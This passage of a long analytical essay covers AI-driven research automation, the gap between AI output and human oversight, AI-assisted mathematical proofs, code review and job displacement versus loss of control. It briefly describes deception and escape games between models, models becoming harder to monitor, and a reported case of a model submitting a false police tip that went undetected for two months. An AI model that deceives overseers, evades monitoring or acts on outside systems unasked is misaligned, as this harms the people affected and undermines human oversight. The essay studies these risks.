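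All four games differ greatly from a real laboratory. The judges were AI models, so the results apply to people only by analogy. The deceivers were following instructions to deceive, and a model that escapes in a story might not be able to carry out its plan in reality. In the wargame, another model narrated events and decided who had won, and in 12 per cent of the games it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma. The hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to people, but real attackers can spread faults across many files.

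The models in these games also date from early 2025 or before. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that recent models are becoming harder to monitor. Repeating the games with those models would show whether extra ability still helps overseers more than it helps the systems they watch, but the experimenters would still need to know who is lying in each game.

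## What has happened in laboratories, mathematics and software

While researchers ran these experiments, companies were using AI for real work on a scale that no trial could match. By 2026 an AI model was writing most of the code at one leading laboratory. In November a mathematician used a model from the same company to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet in the same year AI failed to invent a decent training method or write an acceptable conference paper. Differences in what each record counts explain much of this contrast.

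### More code at Anthropic

Clark told the IMF audience that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. *When AI builds itself*, which he wrote with Marina Favaro in June, reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the news site The Decoder. The two figures do not show a trend, because one covers researchers and the other engineers, and they start from different years.

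Claude also wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software in May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* points out that this is a share of code, which a popular post had misreported as the share of engineers who had "moved to agents". Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its programming tool, Claude Code. If output has grown eightfold and people write a little under a fifth of it, they write about one and a half times as much as in 2024, so Claude's code would be adding to theirs rather than replacing it.

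Much of the additional code may be work that nobody would have bothered with before. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* describes an engineer who used Claude in April to make more than 800 fixes for one persistent type of error in the service that customers' programs connect to. Fixes like these make a product more reliable but do not advance work on the next model. Developers also have to choose which ideas to try and wait for training runs to finish, and writing more code does not speed up either.

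Anthropic's other measure is closer to the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion. It is the share of steps in developing a model that Claude does mostly or wholly by itself. The company says this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to over 25 per cent by November. Development need not have become much faster yet, because the steps left to people are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. If all the steps took equally long and followed one another, a share of 25 per cent would make development at most a third faster, and the share would have to reach at least 90 per cent to make it ten times as fast. A steadily rising share could therefore make little difference for a while and then a great deal. In practice the steps differ in length, and Claude may have taken over the short ones first.

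### What is still unmeasured

These figures measure how much work AI does, but not whether people are still checking it properly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would cover both. Its central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Automation could narrow the gap or widen it. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and AI systems leave fuller logs of their work than people do. But the systems also produce more to check, and people who stop doing the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it carries out, because a company with enough reviewers and good tools can still skip the review to save money.

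| What to record | What it would help to show | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers, and spending on computers compared with staff | Whether machines are replacing researchers | Fairly low |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether the hours saved on coding go into checking | Moderate |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much depends on AI's judgement | Moderate |
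| What AI systems have permission to do | How much they could do without asking | Moderate |
| Incidents in which AI subverts people's control | How often systems work against their overseers | Higher |
| Reviews, after the fact, of how well oversight worked | How many errors got past people | Highest |

The last row bears most directly on whether people are keeping up, and it is the hardest to fill in. When Chan and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence on how often AI-introduced errors get past human review, or on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. They suggest that companies report some of the more sensitive figures to governments confidentially.

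Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on bugs behind past outages of its chatbot, and The Executive Brief reports that the reviewer caught about a third of them. That is a useful improvement, because every one of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. The test doesn't show how many faults get past the human and automated reviewers together, especially faults that never cause an outage.

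### Four thousand problems and 372 answers

Mathematicians can more precisely measure the gap between producing results and checking them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released the 722 papers mentioned earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups of results and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9 per cent.

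*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The solutions covered 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

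The release included a complete proof in Lean for 42 per cent of the problems. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in these proofs matched the original problems, and someone has to read the papers to check the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, because judging papers in ordinary language is laborious and people often get it wrong.

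Writing the papers cost little by comparison. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, which would pay for only a little of an expert's time.

If each of the 372 results took two specialists three months to absorb, the whole release would require 186 person-years of work. A profession with tens of thousands of researchers could manage that once. A similar release every month would occupy more than 2,200 specialists full time, and they would have to be in the right fields.

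### Correct before anyone knows why

A counterexample is often the easiest kind of result to check. By July 2026 one found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can reverse the map.

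You can confirm such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, since no formula could send that place back to both. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, and most of the others were proofs of general statements, which usually take longer to check.

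People can also make sure they understand an AI's argument before they publish it. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

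The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no explanatory paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

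Computers checked the proof almost at once. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the results as they came in. All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. By about 18:17, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether each step is valid, had accepted them all. An independently written checker then checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

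The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code successfully.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
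4. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The first and third points deal with the weakness in most of OpenAI's certificates, which is that a computer might correctly check the wrong theorem. Williams says the proof could now be wrong only if every checker has an unnoticed bug.

People know that the hypothesis is true, but the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), says, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) had already described this situation in September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. It distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check and which gives certainty, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere.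 People used to get both together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding its main ideas.

De Toffoli and Duede conclude that AI has not solved a problem until it provides both. That seems too strict. Hundreds of papers assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and their conclusions are now proven, whether or not anyone understands the proof of the hypothesis. But mathematicians wanted that proof mainly for its ideas, which they do not yet have.

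### How long digestion takes

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from November by how well people had digested them. The first, on an equation for fluids without friction, had a proof written for people to read. The paper for the second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, was technically readable and its strategy was clear, but it still needed proper writing. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last. Tao expected that people would take some time to digest it and was glad there was at least a human author to ask.

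Alpöge wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language came to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take about twelve years.

Nobody will read the proof that way, because it is already being shortened. Rubinstein (2026) posted a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements that it does not prove outright. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026)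 offered a short derivation on 2 December, but it too leaves an essential bound unproved. After twelve days, people had readable accounts of how the argument fits together, but they still had to trust the Lean code for a crucial estimate missing from each.

This is fast progress, and AI did some of the work. It also suggests that the main obstacle is the proof's length, and that people may be able to understand its ideas. Zador, who is not a mathematician and generated his analysis automatically, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new branch of mathematics. Alpöge bets that most of the 60,000 pages will prove unnecessary.

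Williams expects mathematicians to spend the next few months studying the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. Mathematicians will have less attention left for the 372 problems from October, and some of those may go years without an interested reader.

Opinions differ on whether Alpöge should have waited, and Romero (2026) collects several in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad of Stanford was outraged that Alpöge had published a proof he did not fully understand. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, said the proof could rank among the greatest results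 in mathematics once people understand it properly.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent weeks making arguments with significant AI input readable before they announced an earlier result on fluids in September, according to Tao (2026), who heard some of the key ideas from Buckmaster by telephone. Mathematicians get little credit for this work, since the profession mostly rewards whoever proves a theorem first. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao asked his colleagues to put more value on exposition and refereeing, and on finding a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". Without such a change, the backlog could last even if people are capable of clearing it. In another September post, Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution can spoil a problem as a source of further advances.

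The backlog has not caused anyone to lose control of anything, because a theorem does nothing by itself. The same delay would matter more for a new AI training method. A laboratory could confirm from test scores that the method works and start using it the same day, long before anyone could explain why it works or what else it does to the model.

### Twice as many changes to review

Programmers have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work, so people still have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled their number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and the share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise.

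This is good evidence that AI did not flood the company with obviously broken code, but weaker evidence that quality held up. If the company used to merge 100 changes a month and revert two, it would now merge 200 and revert four, leaving twice as many failures to clean up. A company also reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and a subtle security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The order to double output may also have affected the number of changes, because a developer can meet such a target by splitting one large change into two small ones.

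As the study's title suggests, reviewers became the bottleneck. If they have twice as many changes to review in the same hours, they must spend half as long on each, let changes queue, or hand some of the checking to AI. If they spend less time on each change, a steady rate of reversions could mean that the code is as good as ever or that reviewers are missing more faults. The planted-fault test suggested earlier would show which is true.

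### Two months to notice a false tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done no harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

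Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and this version was about nine months old at the time. The false tip was also neither fast nor hard to understand. Anyone who looked at the right log could presumably have seen what was wrong with it, so the delay was a failure of attention. The problem was again volume, even though Anthropic has more reason than most companies to watch its models closely.

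Two months is also more than four times the 14 days that Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes one way for such actions to reach the outside world, but it doesn't help anyone notice them sooner.

### Why the records and the tests disagree

AI looks like a poor researcher in the controlled tests and a brilliant one in mathematics, partly because the published mathematical results are selected. OpenAI published the 372 problems on which it had results but not the 3,600 or so on which it had none. A system with that success rate, about 9 per cent, would fail on both of two randomly chosen problems more than 80 per cent of the time, so the two rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues are what one would expect from it. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results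 in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. That number matters because ten successes in twenty attempts would mean something quite different from ten in a thousand.

Mathematics also has a checker, Lean, that is very hard to fool. In Epoch's test, the models repeated training runs until they got a lucky score, but luck can't get a false step past Lean. AI also does well at other work that can be scored reliably. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. In a safety project that month, nine Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a measured performance gap, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes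 80% of its own code*.

People also helped in ways that the tests did not allow. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, worked with Claude throughout and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that it had not at the start. He also used an internal model, as OpenAI did in October, whereas outside testers mostly have to use what the companies sell. Forecasts are limited in the same way. Zador recalls that five weeks before the announcement, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was out of AI's reach and suggested that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050.

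In software, the two kinds of evidence measure different things. METR timed programmers on single tasks in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them by 19 per cent. A study by He and colleagues counted the changes that programmers finished using later tools. Both results could hold for the same programmer. If each task takes her 19 per cent longer but she can supervise agents on three tasks at once, she finishes about two and a half times as many in the same time.

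The results in mathematics are better evidence about an intelligence explosion if AI research can work the same way. A success rate of 9 per cent is enough when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and a machine can identify the successes overnight. But an idea for training a better model may take weeks of computing to test at full scale, and even then researchers may not know whether the resulting model is honest.

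## How losing control differs from losing jobs

In October 2016 *WIRED* published a conversation about AI between President Barack Obama and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Obama said that most people were not spending much time worrying about the singularity, but were worrying about whether a machine would take their job. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that AI promised a far more productive economy but could also increase inequality and "suppress wages".

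People often confuse losing jobs with losing control, because the same machines could cause both. Economic displacement is the loss of jobs, wages or bargaining power by people whose work machines can do. It can happen without any loss of control. For example, a program might replace an engineer while her former manager can still switch it off.

In *Two Singularities*, the British writer Calum Chace (2015) described an "economic singularity" alongside the technological one. Chace (2025) defines the economic singularity as the moment when there are no longer any jobs for the vast majority of people. He calls it a singularity because he thinks the normal rules of economic life would stop working, and nobody knows what should replace them. In 2015 he expected it well before superintelligence. By 2025 he expected a gap of only a few years between the two, and thought 2040 was a very reasonable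 possibility for the economic singularity.

Economists usually reply that automation has always created new jobs. Chace accepts that this was true in the past, but sees no reason why people rather than machines should get the new jobs once machines can think. He gives the example of horses. America had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses now. The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Chace's main evidence that this time is different is a set of impressive demonstrations, which people also cited in every earlier automation boom. That was a fair criticism of a book from the 2010s, though the demonstrations have since become products. The horse example also shows that losing jobs differs from losing control, since horses lost their work but had never been in charge.

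### What each loss involves

| | Loss of control | Economic displacement |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | The ability to check, correct or stop AI systems | Jobs, wages or bargaining power |
| Who is harmed | Potentially everyone, including the systems' owners | Workers whose work machines can do, while owners and customers may gain |
| AI required | Any system people can't stop in time | Any system that does a job well enough and cheaply enough |
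| Speed | Minutes to decades | Usually years, as companies reorganise |
| Can people reverse it? | Perhaps not, if the systems resist or nobody can do without them | Usually, at a price |
| Policies that answer it | Monitoring, restricted access, limits on capability or pace | Income support, retraining, taxes on the owners of machines |

The most important difference for politics is who is harmed. If a bank replaces its clerks with software, the clerks lose and the bank gains, so the bank will pay lobbyists to keep the software legal. If nobody can correct the software any longer, the bank loses too. No company wants that outcome, but each may still move towards it, because a company that goes a little faster keeps the extra profit while everyone shares the risk.

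Most policies that would protect people's jobs would not help them keep control of AI, and vice versa. A guaranteed income would support call-centre workers who lose their jobs, but it would not help a reviewer who has a trillion words to check. Those workers would not benefit from a 60-day wait before a new model may work on its successor. Slowing down automation is an exception, because it gives overseers more time and keeps workers scarce for longer. A rule that a person must approve each decision can also protect both jobs and control, but it protects only jobs if that person has ten seconds for each decision.

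### Four combinations

Reliable machines that follow instructions could cause mass unemployment without people losing control of them. Suppose driverless lorries, automated warehouses and office software put 40 per cent of a country's workers out of a job within ten years. Each system does one kind of work, engineers can read its logs, and a minister can order it shut down. The loss of income is a terrible problem, but parliament still has the means to deal with it. On a smaller scale, automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators while telephone companies kept control of the exchanges.

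People could also lose control while nearly everyone still had a job. AI research employs few people, so a company could automate all of it without visibly changing the national unemployment rate. If the resulting system escaped its developers' control, nurses, drivers and teachers would still go to work the next week. People might keep working for years, since a system without capable robots would depend on them to run power stations and chip factories.

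People would lose both their jobs and control if superintelligent systems did nearly all the work and nobody could correct them. Many people picture this future when they hear the word "singularity", which may be why they treat the two losses as one.

In the remaining case, people keep both their jobs and their control. AI makes workers more productive, customers buy more of what they produce, and people check the results. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this outcome. Most occupations are probably still in this position.

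Detecting both job losses and a loss of control would therefore require tracking unemployment and testing human oversight, because each measure would miss the other problem.

### Ford's paradox

Martin Ford, an American software entrepreneur, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that job losses might prevent the singularity from happening at all. His argument runs:

1. Most routine jobs need less capable machines than a singularity does, so companies will automate those jobs first.
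2. People who lose their jobs stop buying things.
3. Companies that can't sell what they already make have no reason to invest in better machines.
4. The investment that a singularity requires therefore dries up before it arrives.

Chace argues that if the owners of the machines retreated to fortified islands and let everyone else starve, their machines would be useless because no customers would be left.

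Ford's assumption that machines would work their way up from routine jobs to difficult ones now looks doubtful. AI systems reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad while people were still cleaning offices and driving most lorries. If AI research is among the first kinds of work that companies automate, an intelligence explosion could begin before many people had lost their jobs.

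The third step assumes that investment has to end in sales to wage earners. Wage earners are important customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output and that about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. But governments, owners of machines and other companies also buy things. An AI company could sell chip designs to a chip maker, which sells chips to the AI company, with hardly any households involved. Such an economy would be of little use to most people, but demand would not have collapsed.

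Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so there is clearly still demand for better AI. But mass unemployment has not happened, so Ford's mechanism remains untested. The spending does show that investors will pay for machines years before they know who will buy the output. A fall in demand would have to reach them quickly to stop an intelligence explosion that took months. If investors pull back before then, the flat spending on tokens that Quiggin describes is a likelier reason than a shortage of wages.

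### Wages after AGI

Economists have worked out more carefully what would happen to wages as machines took over more work. Their models differ mainly on whether some essential work will always be left for people.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy in which one kind of work is a poor substitute for another. As with Nordhaus's houses and haircuts, whatever machines do well becomes cheap, and spending shifts to the work that people still do. The paper calls that work the "weak links", because the whole economy can't grow much faster than the output of that work.

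How income divides between the owners of machines and workers depends on a race:

capital's share / labour's share = (β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (*K* / *L*)^ρ

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, *K* is the amount of capital and *L* is the number of workers. ρ is below zero and falls further as tasks become harder to substitute for one another. If ρ is −1, machines do half the tasks and there are two units of capital per worker, the right-hand side is 1/2, so workers get two-thirds of all income. If machines then come to do 90 per cent of the tasks, the first factor rises 81-fold, and workers' share falls unless capital per worker also grows at least 81-fold.

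In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Labour's share of income settles at about two-thirds, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. This result holds only because machines never take over all of them.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens to wages as machines become able to do more of the work people do. They rank tasks by how much computing each one needs, and assume that machines can do increasingly demanding tasks over time. If there is no limit to how demanding human tasks can be, and enough of them are very demanding, wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually become able to do it and wages collapse, because a worker is then worth only as much as a machine that does the same work.

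Wages can also fall before that. As machines take over more work, displaced people crowd into the remaining jobs, until an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine. This is a problem for Chace's prediction of an "avalanche", in which nearly everyone stays employed until machines can do the last few human jobs, and then nearly everyone loses work at once. People might stay employed until late, but at much lower pay. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the same model as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and new capital, which raises them by making the remaining human work more valuable.

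Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant fraction of tasks in each period | They keep rising, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
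| Large early burst | Machines quickly take many jobs, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

Output grows about ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios as in the first scenario. Society can soften the fall in wages by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs".

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines can do all work if given enough computing power. A person's wage can then never exceed the cost of the computing that would replace her. If that computing costs $30 an hour, she earns at most $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work,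 possibly with people alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

This could take years. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, and one human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all existing computers. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as Lermen assumes, computers would catch up in about nine to thirteen years. Restrepo's limit on labour's share would drop below one half only after that. The estimate is very rough, because a machine may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

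He also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce everything the old way and get their old wages. Korinek and Suh's collapse seems to contradict this, but the two papers start from different places. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing at all. Today's workers earn more than they would there, because they are scarce compared with the machines they work with, so their wages could fall a long way without breaking his guarantee. He adds that the logic fails if other resources are also scarce, since the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for land and energy. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as he discloses.)

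Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous argument possible. But these definitions treat machines as capital that does what its owners want and has no aims of its own. The no-AGI zone, for example, assumes that people could still decide to leave the AGI economy, keep their land and switch off the machines inside the zone. Restrepo's argument about wages therefore should not reassure someone who doubts that people will keep control.

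The models can't test Ford's paradox either. Korinek and Suh use a single representative household that owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. When its wages collapse, its income from machines makes up the difference and it keeps spending. In reality, some households own many shares and others own none.

### Displacement so far

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI agents can do by themselves. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, who had already been paid for them. The projects range from architecture to game development, and a typical one had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

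In October 2025 the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5 per cent on the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a pass rate of 41.3 per cent for that model in November 2026, against about 18 to 21 per cent for the other models in its comparison.

The score of 41.3 per cent is a share of the projects, not of the money paid for them. The cheaper half of the projects cost $200 or less each, so they total at most $24,000 out of about $144,000. An agent that completed only those would score 50 per cent but earn at most a sixth of the money. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to a client, which is a large part of many freelancers' jobs. Someone also has to check which two projects in five are good enough, and Mazeika and colleagues paid people to do this because they considered it too difficult for automated graders.

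Software development shows how much such human steps can limit the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers saved 40 per cent more changes to their code when they used tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use did not rise.

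Demirer and colleagues explain this with Aghion and colleagues' idea of weak links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so each is a very poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of such a model, where the two count equally at the start, raising the AI input by 180 per cent increases output by 24 per cent, and raising it without limit increases output by only 26 per cent. As long as the estimate holds, AI makes developers' remaining work more valuable instead of replacing them. The estimate would stop holding if AI took over the human steps too, and data from current tools can't show how soon that will happen.

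The best-known studies of employment date from 2025 and partly disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both could be right, since a company can stop hiring beginners without changing anyone's pay. Both use data from before AI agents could complete two in five freelance projects, so neither is much of a guide to 2027.

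### How losing jobs could lead to losing control

Kulveit and colleagues think that losing jobs and losing control do not stay separate in the long run. They argue that people could lose control of civilisation without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any system plotting to take over.

In their account, people influence large institutions explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because governments, companies and armies need people to work for them and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. We hardly notice this implicit influence because it has never been absent. Even brutal governments have depended on soldiers and taxpayers.

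If machines do the work, that dependence ends. A government that raises its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that let AI decide. These losses of control also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put these to more profitable use.

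*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the harsher outcome as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot meet their basic needs. On this view, income support is also a safety measure. It would do less about relative disempowerment, because people who live on a payment they have no power to defend depend on the goodwill of whoever pays it.

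People can keep their influence after institutions stop needing their labour, at least if they already have strong laws and elections. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil and still answers to its citizens. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, so neither example shows what happens when institutions need nobody's labour.

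The philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, whereas real people organise, strike, pass laws and change their minds. He proposes the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. Fear of AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists, just as a bank can fail merely because its customers believe it will.

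This is a good reason to distrust any smooth curve that ends in disempowerment. The doomsday equation for population failed because millions of couples changed their behaviour. Jedlička is a little unfair, though, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They say people may find it hard because the institutions they would use to resist are also coming to need them less, and a strike, for example, works only while an employer needs the strikers. If both papers are right, resistance is likely, and it will work much better early than late.

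### Which worry crowds out the other

Some people complain that talk of the singularity distracts from harm that is already happening. Others reply that talk about jobs makes AI sound like one more wave of automation. Kulveit and colleagues make a version of the second complaint. They think the economic debate often focuses on whether a few people will gain too much power, and should also consider whether people will hand power to machines. Each complaint applies to some of the four cases. A government that prepared only for a singularity would leave the 40 per cent without an income, while preparing only for unemployment would leave it with no plan for the system that escaped on Friday.

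In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman answers no to both questions. He considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, and wants people to pay attention to how others now use AI to concentrate power, manipulate people or evade responsibility. He doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human direction, because the great advances in science came from new concepts rather than faster work within old ones.

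Klainerman doesn't expect mathematicians to become obsolete either, because he thinks their real work is finding concepts. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. If AI can produce proofs like Abel's, Klainerman would be glad to spend his time finding concepts like Galois's.

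The essay appeared before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its remark that handing all theorem proving to AI is "still far from today's reality" already seems dated. Its distinction between proving and understanding holds up better, since mathematicians are still looking for the ideas in that proof. But Klainerman gives no strong reason why machines could not find concepts too. He says that nobody has explained how they would, but until recently nobody had explained how machines would find famous proofs either.

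His recommendations resemble those of the people whose fears he dismisses. He wants researchers to direct AI's work and take responsibility for the results, and companies to build powerful tools instead of machines meant to surpass people at everything. His reasons are largely about credit, training and the purpose of mathematics, and he says little about AI takeover.

Losing jobs can lead to losing control by reducing training, a more direct link than any in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Doctoral students learn by extending other people's results, and Klainerman points out that they can now ask AI to do much of this for them. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI may already be finding it harder to get a first job. The people who can spot a subtle mistake in a proof or a program mostly learned by working on simpler ones for years. If companies and universities stop training beginners because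 machines are cheaper, they will still have experienced reviewers for a while, but few people to replace them when they retire.

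## Surveys, forecasts and declarations that the singularity has begun

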